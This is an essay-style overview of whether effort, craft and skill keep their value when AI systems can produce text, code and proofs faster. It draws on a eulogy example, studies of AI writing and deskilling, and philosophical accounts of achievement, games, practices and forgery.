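# Effort, craft and skill when AI can do the work faster

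## What changes when a machine can do the work faster?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, computer code and mathematical proofs from a written request, often in a small fraction of the time a person would need. Until recently, anyone who wanted a good essay, program or proof had to do the work or find another person to do it, so there was little practical reason to ask what the work was worth apart from its result. Now that people can get the result without doing the work, writers, programmers, mathematicians, teachers and anyone with a difficult letter to send commonly face that question. The debate draws on philosophy, experiments with makers and audiences, the economics of human-made goods, and research into what happens to skills that people stop using.

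A woman whose father has died can write his eulogy herself over two evenings, or she can type some notes into an AI system and have a draft in a minute. Suppose the two texts would be equally good.

*ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity* (Zahn, 2023) describes Tori McCun, a data specialist in New York whose father died suddenly in June 2023. Grief and stress had weakened her resolve to write a eulogy, so she had ChatGPT ask her questions about him. She gave it her own memories and her siblings', then edited the draft it produced. The speech got a glowing response, but her three sisters, who had had misgivings from the start, were still uneasy about it months later.

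Nobody in that family seems to have been arguing about whether the speech was good. They disagreed about something else, and it helps to separate four questions that people often run together:

- Is the result as good?
- Was doing the work worth something to her?
- Do the listeners receive the same thing?
- Will she be able to write the next one alone?

### How good the machine's work is

By late 2026, it is fair to suppose that AI does a great deal of work as well as a capable person. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate writing programmes, compete with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Judging the passages blind, the same writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt alone, but the AI passage in 62% once the models had trained further on each author's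 complete works. A group of 131 lay judges preferred the AI's writing in both conditions. In code, the evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a large program to a new language in 11 days. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed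 it with several checking programs the day after Alpöge announced it. On 20 November, the day he announced that proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

The prose result has limits. The passages were only 200–450 words long, and imitating a famous novelist is a different job from writing a speech about one's father. An AI system also knows nothing about the father beyond what the daughter types. Melissa Buckley, who used ChatGPT to prepare a wedding message for her stepson, told Zahn, "ChatGPT is only going to give you what you put into it." So the minute in the example covers the drafting but not the time the daughter spends remembering her father. Even so, an argument for slow human work is weak if it depends on the machine's version being poor, because that assumption is already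 wrong in many cases and will probably be wrong in more.

### When the answers come apart

If the daughter delegates the whole eulogy, she may read out a better speech than she could have written, but she will get no practice at writing one. If she writes it herself, the speech may be clumsy, yet she may value the two evenings she spent on it for the rest of her life. They might matter to her because she spent them going through his letters, even if her writing doesn't improve. She might also learn a lot from an AI system that explains how eulogies work, and still find the experience miserable.

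Sometimes the question about the next eulogy doesn't arise. Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026) is about Donna Guthrie, who had recently turned 80 and had lost her brother in May when she asked ChatGPT to write her own obituary. She won't need a second one, so the remaining question is whether writing it has value in itself. For someone wondering how others might remember her, the wondering seems to be a large part of the point.

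The Riemann proof is a stranger case, because the result is beyond reproach but almost nobody can learn anything from it except that the hypothesis is true, not even why it is true. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the attempt passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

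People can also respond differently to the same words depending on who they think wrote them. In *Bot or not*, a study by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and co-authors, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by either a person or an AI. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI's story as better and more absorbing, but they also rated a story higher when they believed a human had written it. Another 905 adults tried to guess where the stories came from and did no better than chance. The daughter's audience would probably be no better at guessing, so their response could depend a good deal on what she tells them.

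An apology, like a eulogy, is a harder test of this than fiction, since few people read a short story to find out whether the author means it. Zahn reported an experiment at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in which participants read identical apologies from a colleague. Those who heard that the colleague had used AI tools were less likely to believe that the emotion was genuine and less likely to forgive. Alice MacLachlan, a philosopher who works on the ethics of apology, told Zahn that people expect such words to come from the heart and to be crafted with care. AI can help with the crafting, but McCun's sisters were uneasy about whether it makes the words less heartfelt.

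People also move from one question to another without noticing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers after telling them that they had picked AI passages over human ones. Many had lost confidence in their own taste, and they began to see the purpose of writing in process and intention rather than in the quality of the prose. They changed what counted just after they had lost on the old measure, which is a reason to examine the new answer closely but hardly refutes it. The quality of a page and the worth of writing it were always separate matters, but these writers had never needed to distinguish them before.

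### The basic terms

Effort is the mental or physical exertion a person puts into a task. It doesn't guarantee quality, and time is a poor measure of it. The daughter could spend two evenings mostly looking out of the window, or forty minutes working harder than she has all year. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's list of prize-winning works that involved AI, includes the case of Kamome Ashizawa, who made 101 stories with AI in three weeks and entered a Japanese short-story competition, the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award. A hundred of the stories were mostly machine-generated, but Ashizawa wrote most of the other one by hand, and it won a prize in 2022. That story presumably took far more effort than any of the others, which the average time per story would not show.

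Craft is skilled making, learned by practice, in which the maker cares about doing the work well for its own sake. A programmer who tidies code that already works, and that no customer will see, is showing craft. Effort alone isn't craft, because a person can work hard at digging a ditch without caring about the work.

A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. The eulogy has instrumental value if it consoles the mourners, and an AI draft that consoles them equally well has just as much. If the two evenings of remembering have final value, no faster method can supply it, because the evenings themselves are what is valuable. The two kinds of value are easy to confuse. Someone who says "I write to clear my head" is giving an instrumental reason, since a walk that cleared their head equally well would be just as good.

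Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool, as a shopper does with a list or a driver with satellite navigation. It need not do harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. According to the paper, generative AI might have different effects because it takes over the work of composing thoughts, which older tools for storage and calculation left to people. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with little support so far, which seems right.

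Offloading can lead to two different losses, which Berzin and Topol (2025) distinguish for doctors in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*. One is skill atrophy, which they call deskilling, the decline of a skill that a person already had. Their example is an observational study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Margondai and colleagues report that after AI assistance became routine, the share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found a growth that can turn cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the study covered only nineteen doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so it is better as an illustration of atrophy than as proof that it happened.

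Never-skilling happens when a learner fails to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes a trainee doctor who always sees the AI's list of possible diagnoses first and so never practises drawing one up. The article compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

Never-skilling can happen to experienced people as well as the young. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven, so a doctor with decades of practice may meet a condition they have hardly ever seen. Similarly, the daughter may write reports for a living but never have written a eulogy. If she delegates all her writing from now on, her general writing skills may decline, and she will never learn to write a eulogy. Detecting either loss would require looking at how well she writes without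 the AI.

### Degrees of AI use

"She used AI" could describe almost anything. Four degrees are worth keeping apart, and the eulogy can illustrate them all.

- Asking for an explanation. She asks how long a eulogy usually runs and what people tend to put in one, then writes every word herself.
- Editing. She writes the whole speech, and the AI shortens it or mends the grammar.
- Co-writing. Text and ideas go back and forth. McCun's eulogy belongs here, since the AI asked the questions and drafted, while the family remembered and McCun revised.
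- Full delegation. She types in a name, two dates and a few facts, and reads out what comes back.

A programmer can likewise ask the AI what an error message means, have it tidy finished code, take turns with it writing a feature, or hand over the whole feature.

Literary prize entries described as partly AI-created can involve very different uses of AI. The organisers of the Hoshi award counted 491 of the 2,107 entries in its 2026 round as partly AI-created, and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. Yu reports what is known about those three. Shamizui apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi started from material that ChatGPT had produced, corrected its pronouns and logic, and changed the ending. En Shijima said that the work felt more like "choosing" than "writing". Someone asking whether these writers learned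 anything, or deserve their prizes, could reach a different answer for each.

The same vagueness affects reputations. Philippe Jaenada, who won France's Prix Goncourt in November 2026, told French radio that he had used ChatGPT three times while writing his winning novel, according to Entangled Text's *Prix Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada admits he used ChatGPT while writing his novel* (2026). In September, the Académie Goncourt, which awards the prize, had dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel from its longlist over suspected AI use, which Orélien denied.

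In the Bar-Ilan apology study, readers marked down a colleague's apology even though the colleague had a different first language and used AI only for things like translation and sentence completion, which is closer to editing than to delegation. How much of the work AI does may matter even more for learning. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) reports studies suggesting that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort, and that tools that guide a person may help preserve skills.

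Who makes the final decision is worth measuring as well as how much text the AI contributes. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), a study of persuasive writing, separates work in which a person makes the final decision using the AI's output as a reference from work in which the AI makes the final decision. By that test, McCun stayed in charge of a speech that ChatGPT had largely drafted. The Riemann proof is harder to classify. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

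How much a person uses AI can also change over time. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for deciding which tasks to give to generative AI, describes a possible loop. Someone does a task with the AI's help and learns from it. The next time, they judge that the AI can take over the task, and they delegate it. After enough delegation they are out of practice and need help with a task they had once learned to do. The loop is an illustration that nobody has yet measured, but it does mean that how the daughter wrote one eulogy is weak evidence of how she will write the next.

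## Does doing the work yourself have value beyond the result?

If the daughter will never have to write another eulogy, and the AI's draft would console the mourners just as well, any good reason for writing this one herself probably depends on whether doing the work is valuable for its own sake. Philosophers who defend that kind of value often begin by asking what an achievement is.

### The climber and the helicopter passenger

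Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory from her book *Achievement* (2015). On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that ends in a product, such as a finished novel or a person standing on a summit. The person must also bring about the product competently, which means roughly that they know what they are doing. Winning the lottery isn't an achievement because it isn't difficult. Someone who struggles for years with a hopelessly confused idea of how to reach a goal doesn't meet the competence condition. An achievement can still involve a fair amount of luck, as the development of penicillin did.

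A climber and a helicopter passenger who reach the same summit see the same view, and in Bradford's opinion being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, so neither has the better result. But of the two, only the climber has achieved anything, because the passenger did nothing difficult and the competence was the pilot's. If landing there is hard, the pilot may have achieved something too, but in flying rather than climbing. Much like the pilot, someone who works hard at directing an AI system may have achieved something, though not what a person who wrote every line has achieved.

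The passenger may still have been right not to climb. If she were a doctor on her way to an injured mountaineer, climbing for the sake of the achievement would be seriously wrong. Bradford accepts that obligations to other people often give stronger reasons than achievement does. Bradford also treats difficulty as relative to the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people. By the same reasoning, a eulogy is a bigger achievement for a daughter who dreads writing than for one who writes speeches for a living.

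People generally try to avoid difficulty, so it is odd that it should make anything good. Bradford's explanation is perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle, which holds that it is good to exercise characteristically human capacities. Reason is the usual example, and she adds the will. Difficult work exercises the will and competent work exercises reason, so an achievement exercises both. Nomy Arpaly, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that exercising both in the same task is supposed to be worth more than exercising the will in one task and reason in another. On this view, a novelist who delegated her novel to AI and took up cold-water swimming would not have replaced what she gave up, even if she worked just as hard at swimming.

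Anyone who rejects perfectionism can reject this explanation too. For them, Bradford points to people who bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily get better elsewhere. People are free to spend their leisure time on what seems worth doing for its own sake, and they often choose something difficult. This is decent evidence that they value the difficulty itself, but it isn't conclusive, since people also take up hobbies for the company or because they like the smell of bread.

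### Games as unnecessary obstacles

Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka uses that definition to explain why playing games well is good. Suits's full definition has three parts. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means to that goal, such as carrying the ball to the hole. The players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. A farmer who can't afford a machine and harvests by hand also uses inefficient means, but he isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

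Until a few years ago, nearly everyone who wrote a report or a program was in the farmer's position. A person who now drafts by hand, with an AI system available, has moved somewhat closer to the golfer's position, because they have chosen to keep an obstacle that has become optional.

Hurka thinks such a choice can be good in two ways. Overcoming difficulty is good in itself, and so is loving a good thing for the feature that makes it good, as an amateur does when she plays a game because it is hard. Aristotle held that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity. Hurka rejects that as a general rule. Games are his clearest counterexample, because their product is trivial and all the value has to lie in the process. In the other half of the paper, Tasioulas argues that the primary good in games is play rather than achievement. If he is right, games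 support the case for slow work less than they seem to, because someone working slowly, like the daughter, isn't playing.

Hurka also points out a limit to his own argument. Of two equally difficult activities, the one that produces something good is better as an activity. He thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. And if pressing a button could produce food and cure disease, people could still follow all the procedures of farming and medicine, but their work would lack the extra value of feeding or curing anyone. A programmer who writes by hand what an AI system would have written in a minute keeps the difficulty, but her users no longer depend on her for the program, and extra effort can't make up for that loss.

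### Spoons and virtuosos

The claim that difficulty is good seems to imply that a builder could improve his day by digging the foundations with a spoon, which hardly anyone believes. Bradford considers the similar case of washing all one's clothes with a basin and washboard, and replies that it would be an achievement, but that people have more valuable achievements to pursue. Her reply explains why the builder shouldn't use the spoon, but it also implies that using it would add some value, which many people won't want to accept.

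Hurka has a better answer, because for him difficulty comes mostly from complexity, precision and variety of skill. He illustrates this with a scoring system that he calls artificial. Each goal a person achieves earns one point, plus another for every goal they achieved as a means to it. Suppose a programmer builds a feature out of two components, each of which needs two smaller pieces. The four pieces earn one point each, the two components earn three each and the feature earns seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would earn only seven points. Hurka is also willing to deny significant value to achievements that repeat the same subordinate goal over and over, which resolves the spoon example.

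The scoring also gives a rough picture of delegation, assuming only the programmer's own achievements count. If an AI system writes the four small pieces, she is left with two components worth one point each and a feature worth three, so her total falls from 17 to five. If it writes the whole feature, she has one point at most. But she could get back to 17 by taking on a larger project, with seven goals of her own above the work she delegates. Whether people will be able to do that matters for the "achievement gap" argument below.

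A violin virtuoso can play a very difficult piece perfectly without much effort. If achievement requires difficulty, and difficulty means effort, her playing seems to be worth less than a struggling student's. According to Arpaly's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bradford replies that the piece is still difficult for violinists in general. For the virtuoso herself, the performance may not be much of an achievement, but becoming a virtuoso was. Arpaly finds this reply workable, but she then imagines a poet who has barely practised and writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration. The poet exercised no will in writing the poems or in preparing to write them, yet it is hard to deny that they are achievements.

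The poet is a serious problem for any view that explains the value of doing the work by effort alone. Hurka's emphasis on complexity does better, but speaking one's native language is extremely complex and isn't usually considered an achievement. Perhaps exercising skill and exerting effort are both good, and usually but not always occur together. In any case, the value of the virtuoso's easy performance doesn't carry over to the helicopter passenger's easy ascent, which depends on the pilot's skill rather than the passenger's own.

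### Effort as a cost, and as something people want

A more basic objection is that effort is only a drawback. If two routes lead to the same result, the easier one is better, and choosing the harder one is a mistake. Much of the research in psychology seems to support this. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals usually choose the less demanding of two equally rewarding tasks, that people accept smaller rewards to avoid effort, and that hard tasks make them anxious and frustrated. It is still unclear why thinking feels like a burden (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026, *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*).

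But the paradox in the review's title is that people also seek out effort. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is hard. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is available free. Rats rewarded for pressing a heavy lever later persisted longer at an unrelated task than rats rewarded for pressing a light one, and children rewarded for demanding tasks showed a similar pattern. So it is true but incomplete to call effort a drawback.

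Inzlicht and colleagues distinguish two ways effort could add value. It might make the product seem more valuable, or it might be rewarding in itself. In the first case, a result that would otherwise be worth V to someone becomes worth V + (w × effort × V), where w is the weight the person gives to effort. When people fail, those who value effort for itself have still had that reward, but those who value the product more because of the effort get no reward, and may feel worse than if they had barely tried. The review found more evidence that effort makes products seem more valuable than that it is rewarding in itself.

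The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with IKEA storage boxes. In *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), 52 people at an American university either assembled a plain box or were given an identical one already assembled, and then bid real money for it. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. In a second experiment, with 106 people, builders bid 23 cents for origami frogs and cranes they had folded themselves, while other people bid 5 cents for the same objects. Origami by experienced folders drew bids of 27 cents. Another 14 builders guessed that the average student would pay 21 cents for their cranes, so they seem to have thought that other people would see the value too.

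Labour alone wasn't enough to reliably make people bid more for their own work. In a third experiment, 118 people worked in pairs with small Lego sets. Those who built a set bid 84 cents for their own and 42 cents for their partner's. Those who built a set and then took it apart bid 43 cents for their own and 29 cents for their partner's. That gap was too small to be statistically reliable, even though they had spent more time on the task and could have rebuilt the set in moments. In the last experiment, 39 people worked on storage boxes, and the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid an average of $1.46, compared with 59 cents for those who were stopped.

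The samples and sums of money were small, and the last experiment had no group that received a finished box, so it can't show whether the unfinished work added a little value or none. Still, the results fit the idea that effort raises the value of a product much better than the idea that people value effort for itself. That makes the IKEA effect harder to cite in defence of process over product. The builders liked having made a box, but on this evidence it is hard to say whether they would have minded a machine doing half the work, as long as they finished the box themselves.

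Later studies complicate the explanation. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original result and points to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own, as the mechanism. But in *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022), people who built their own financial portfolios became more attached to them without valuing them more highly or trading them differently. This may be because investors can keep the value of a share in mind more easily than the value of a handmade object such as an origami frog.

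Research on meaning is closer to the daughter's case than the bids on boxes are. Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025), in *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, found across five studies with 2,569 people that participants saw demanding pastimes as more meaningful than undemanding ones. People also differ in how much meaning they find in effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, which covers 3,323 people including students and military veterans, describes this tendency as a stable trait closely linked to industriousness. People who have more of it also tend to report better wellbeing, and presumably have more to lose from a tool that makes everything easy. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, argue that people in general stand to lose meaning, because AI puts outcome before process and removes labour that makes life meaningful.

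Inzlicht and colleagues' 2018 review reports that people give more to a charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. But when they can see an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same cause, they become less willing to take part in the effortful one. The review's explanation is that the effort then "feels meaningless". AI systems now offer such an alternative for almost every kind of desk work. Yet people still climb mountains even though they know helicopters exist, perhaps because the climb is part of what they want, whereas the charity runner's aim is to raise money. If so, AI should reduce motivation more in people who write to get something written than in people who write because they want to be writing.

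How people feel about effort can't settle whether effort has final value. The origami builders were wrong about what other people would pay, and their own high bids might reflect only a need to justify the time they had spent. Rats, pigeons and even locusts value food more after working for it, possibly because anything seems better after an unpleasant experience. Such a process would make people feel that their work was worthwhile whether or not it was. But knowing where a feeling comes from doesn't prove it mistaken. A man whose love for his children has an evolutionary explanation isn't wrong to love them. The experiments do matter to the instrumental case, since a sense of meaning is worth having, and they make it hard to argue that everyone would be happier with less to do.

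### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, writing about automated workplaces, argue that achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful. In their account, how much of an achievement a piece of work is depends on four things: how valuable the output is, how far the worker rather than luck produced it, how much effort, time and training it took, and whether the worker did it voluntarily. Automation tends to reduce the first three, but it usually doesn't affect the fourth unless it narrows a worker's choice of jobs.

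How much of the value of doing the work is lost depends on what role the person still has. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish full replacement by a machine from three kinds of collaboration with one.

| Role left to the person | Example | What shrinks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An AI system takes over a translator's whole job | Everything the translator achieved in it | Achievement in other work or outside work |
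| Supervising | A programmer specifies a feature and an AI system writes it | Effort, and responsibility for the particular solution | Choice of aim, design, judgement of the result |
| Maintaining | A technician keeps a firm's machines running | Direct part in the valuable product | Technical skill in a supporting role |
| Following orders | A warehouse worker walks a route that software planned | Planning and discretion | Physical effort, sometimes more of it |

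Supervising the AI preserves more of the value of doing the work yourself than the other options do, but it doesn't preserve all of it. The people who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, didn't find its winning moves and were surprised by them. Similarly, people who supervise AI systems today often get a good result that they asked for but couldn't have explained how to reach.

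Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, thinks the argument is ambiguous. It might mean that automation removes some opportunities for achievement, which is plainly true, or that it leaves fewer opportunities overall, which is true only if automation destroys more of them than it creates. He describes two ways automation can create opportunities. In "achievement spread", a machine takes over a subordinate task, letting less skilled people succeed at the larger aim. A rural doctor with diagnostic AI may save patients whom only a specialist could have saved before. In an "achievement swap", a machine frees time for other difficult work. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over tedious calculation, and that economists now spend far more time designing their models, which is also hard and more enjoyable.

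Scripter considers the worry that something may stop being an achievement once anyone can do it. If a device let anyone cure any illness by touch, for example, curing people would be wonderful but not an achievement. He replies that diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks, and that the others remain difficult.

That reply was stronger when he made it. It depends on there being hard tasks that the machine can't do, and there are far fewer of those now, at least in software. People who supervise AI systems do have new and harder projects to take on, and deciding what to build and whether the result is sound still takes skill. But an AI system may soon do those projects too, and people can't keep moving to harder ones for ever. Scripter also expects achievement to spread most reliably where people aren't competing. Doctors don't lose when other doctors cure more patients, but novelists who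 want the same prize can lose it to each other.

### Goods that only participants get

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) defends doing the work on grounds that rely less on difficulty. He imagines a child who plays chess only because an adult has promised sweets, with extra sweets for winning. The child has every reason to cheat. But the child may in time come to care about the analytical skill, imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for, and would then defeat only himself by cheating. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which a person can get in many ways, while the goods internal to a practice can be gained only through that practice or one very like it, and only people with experience of it can fully recognise them.

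That child could now cheat most easily by using a chess program on a phone, which would win the sweets but provide none of the goods internal to chess. Programs have been able to beat the world's best players since the late 1990s, and people still play chess in enormous numbers, which is fairly good evidence that internal goods can survive a superior machine. But chess was always an unnecessary obstacle, and nobody needed the result. In programming or mathematics, people want the results for other reasons, so the internal goods are just as real but have to compete with a demand for output.

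In MacIntyre's account, the standards and even the goals of a practice change over time, so working with AI could become a practice with its own standards, or part of an existing one. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to take part in a practice than to preserve any one technique. It also doesn't apply to all skilled work, since he counts architecture as a practice but not bricklaying.

In *The Craftsman* (2008), Richard Sennett describes craftsmanship as the desire to do a job well for its own sake, and he finds it among Linux programmers as well as carpenters. He worries about computer-aided design because an architect who repeatedly draws a site by hand comes to know it in a way that one who lets the software draw it may not. This argument is largely instrumental, since it values drawing by hand for what it teaches the architect. If another exercise taught the same things, Sennett's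 argument would be much weaker, though the desire to do the job well would remain.

David Pye, a furniture designer, gave a more precise account of what the maker contributes. In *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968), he distinguished the workmanship of certainty from the workmanship of risk. In the first, the process determines the quality of the result beforehand. In the second, the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care throughout the job. His examples are printing for certainty and writing with a pen for risk. The workmanship of risk doesn't require hand tools, and Pye didn't claim that it is always better, since much of it is bad.

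Generative AI doesn't fit either of Pye's categories well. Nobody can be sure what a request will produce, but the quality of the draft doesn't depend on the person's care while the system is producing it. Their judgement comes in before and after, in what they ask for and what they accept, and a person who revises closely brings back some of Pye's risk. En Shijima, the prize-winning writer who said that working with AI felt more like "choosing", was describing this shift in where judgement is used. Choosing can take great skill, but it is also very easy to do badly without noticing, because the draft looks finished when it arrives, whereas a half-cut dovetail joint is visibly unfinished.

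### Work that was never craft

The objection that most paid work was never like playing chess or cutting dovetails is a correct reply to nostalgia. People have always spent their days stapling, filing and typing up minutes that no one reads, and it would be good if AI took over the minutes. Scripter makes a related point about one of Danaher and Nyholm's examples. Choosing a route through a warehouse was never much of an achievement, so when software chooses it instead, the worker mainly loses autonomy.

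In his *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844, Karl Marx argued that wage labour alienates workers in four ways. The product belongs to someone else and comes to have power over them. The activity isn't their own, so they feel at home only when they aren't working. They lose touch with free, conscious making, which Marx thought was distinctive of human beings, and they become estranged from one another. In notes on the economist James Mill from the same year, he described the alternative, in which a person expresses their individuality in making a thing and enjoys knowing that it meets another person's need.

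On this account, work done slowly and by hand can still be alienated, as it was for a clerk copying contracts in 1844. Alienation depends on who controls the work and what it is for, so the same AI system can reduce it for one person and increase it for another. A translator who uses AI for her invoices and spends the afternoon on a poem has less alienated work than before. Another translator's work becomes more alienated when her agency starts paying her to correct machine output quickly, to a standard she didn't choose. The complaint about drudgery is a reason to give AI to the first translator, but it doesn't justify what the agency did to the second, who lost her craft.

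People can also look for achievement outside their jobs. Bradford counts subsistence farming, raising children at home and spare-time carpentry as lives of achievement. They would remain so if office jobs disappeared, though people would still need money for materials such as timber.

### If no effort were necessary

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the extreme case, a "solved world" in which technology can do everything that people now need effort for. People would lose more than their jobs, because many of the activities they expect to fill their time after work also depend on effort being useful. Going to the gym has less point if a drug makes people equally fit, and so does shopping if a machine is better at choosing what they would like. Machines might even be better than parents at some of what parents do for their children.

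Bostrom doesn't conclude that life there would be bad. Its inhabitants could have great pleasure and rich experience, and they could give themselves artificial purposes by adopting goals that only their own effort can satisfy, as Suits's golfers do on a much smaller scale. Hurka's objection about the button applies here, since nobody in such a world could have the particular good of curing a person who would otherwise have stayed ill. But Hurka also thinks that such a world could be better on balance than one with useful work, and it is hard to disagree, since very few people would choose to preserve cancer so that oncologists could achieve something by treating it.

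Some purposes might survive without anyone having to invent them. Bostrom suggests that traditions and ties to other people can call for a person's own participation, which a machine's help can't replace. Honouring the dead is a plausible example. If the daughter owes her father some of her attention, nobody else can give it for her, and she owes it whether or not the speech is difficult or good. But she may not have to write the speech herself. Spending two evenings with his letters might be enough, even if an AI system wrote every word she read out.

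## Does a work mean less when AI did most of the making?

The mourners didn't see the daughter spend two evenings with the letters. They hear a speech of perhaps five minutes, and how she got the words may matter to them. Philosophers of art were arguing about a similar problem long before generative AI, mostly over forged paintings.

### The forged Vermeer

Han van Meegeren was a Dutch painter whom critics did not take seriously after the First World War. He planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the experts to praise it, then humiliate them by confessing. Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979) describes how he used badger-hair brushes and ground his own lapis lazuli so that nothing modern would give him away. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, and a leading authority called it Vermeer's masterpiece. The fraud paid so well that van Meegeren kept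 quiet and painted more than a dozen forgeries. He confessed only after the Second World War, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

Nothing on the canvas changed when Han van Meegeren confessed to forging a Vermeer. Alfred Lessing, in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), concluded that a perfect forgery has no aesthetic fault, since a difference that nobody can see can't make a picture better or worse to look at. Van Meegeren lacked originality in a historical sense, because Vermeer had worked out that way of painting light in the seventeenth century and nobody could discover it again in 1937. For Lessing, this lowers van Meegeren's standing as an artist but doesn't make the picture any worse.

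Dutton replies with a story about a piano recording. Smith is dazzled by the speed of a performance of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although he had heard nothing wrong. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because he thought he was admiring something a pianist had done with ten fingers, and no pianist had done it. On this view, every work of art is partly a performance. A Renaissance painter who had to put a red robe beside a blue cloak was solving a problem, and viewers who don't know about this constraint can't fully appreciate how well he solved it. Dutton's objection to forgery is its "misrepresentation of achievement".

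He borrows a test from the philosopher John Dewey. Suppose someone enjoys an object as a primitive carving, then learns that it is a natural accident. It can still be jagged or graceful, but it can no longer be witty or economical. The test also works on prose. A eulogy drafted by AI can still be clear and sad, but it is harder to call it brave or restrained unless the daughter decided what to put in and what to leave out.

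Dutton had no objection to speeded-up recordings as long as people knew what they were hearing, and he could imagine listeners accepting them and praising the engineers. But he also quoted the philosopher Kendall Walton's comment that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because it was too easy to be impressive. The same reasoning applies to people who use AI. If the daughter spends a minute on her speech and admits it, she no longer misrepresents what she did, but her listeners have little to admire her for.

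Dutton overreaches when he says that anyone who thinks forgery makes no aesthetic difference is attacking the idea of art. People enjoy humming tunes without knowing or caring who wrote them. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) may offer a better answer to Lessing, that undetected forgeries distort people's understanding of other works. Van Meegeren's career fits this argument. According to Dutton, his later fakes looked less and less like Vermeers, but experts accepted them partly because they resembled fakes the experts had already accepted. What people can see in a picture depends on what they have learned from other pictures, so Lessing can't treat its appearance as wholly separate from its history.

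Benjamin (1936), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, was more interested in the object than in the maker's achievement. He argued that even a perfect reproduction lacks the original's "presence in time and space". He used "aura" for the authority that a thing has because it is the one original, with its own place and history. This idea is of limited use against AI, because one copy of a novel is as good as another, whoever wrote it, so readers have no original to miss. The father's letters have an aura because he held that paper. The daughter's speech may have something like one too, since she gives it once, in one room, but that would be true whether or not ChatGPT had drafted it.

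### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has a different reason for thinking that AI work offers an audience less. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) describes art as the result of making many choices. By his admittedly rough count, a person who writes a 10,000-word story makes about 10,000 choices, and a person who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which produces bland work, or by imitating one writer, which produces derivative work. Chiang thinks the small choices matter as much as the large ones, unlike the people he mentions who offer novelists a great idea in return for half the proceeds and treat writing the sentences as a nuisance.

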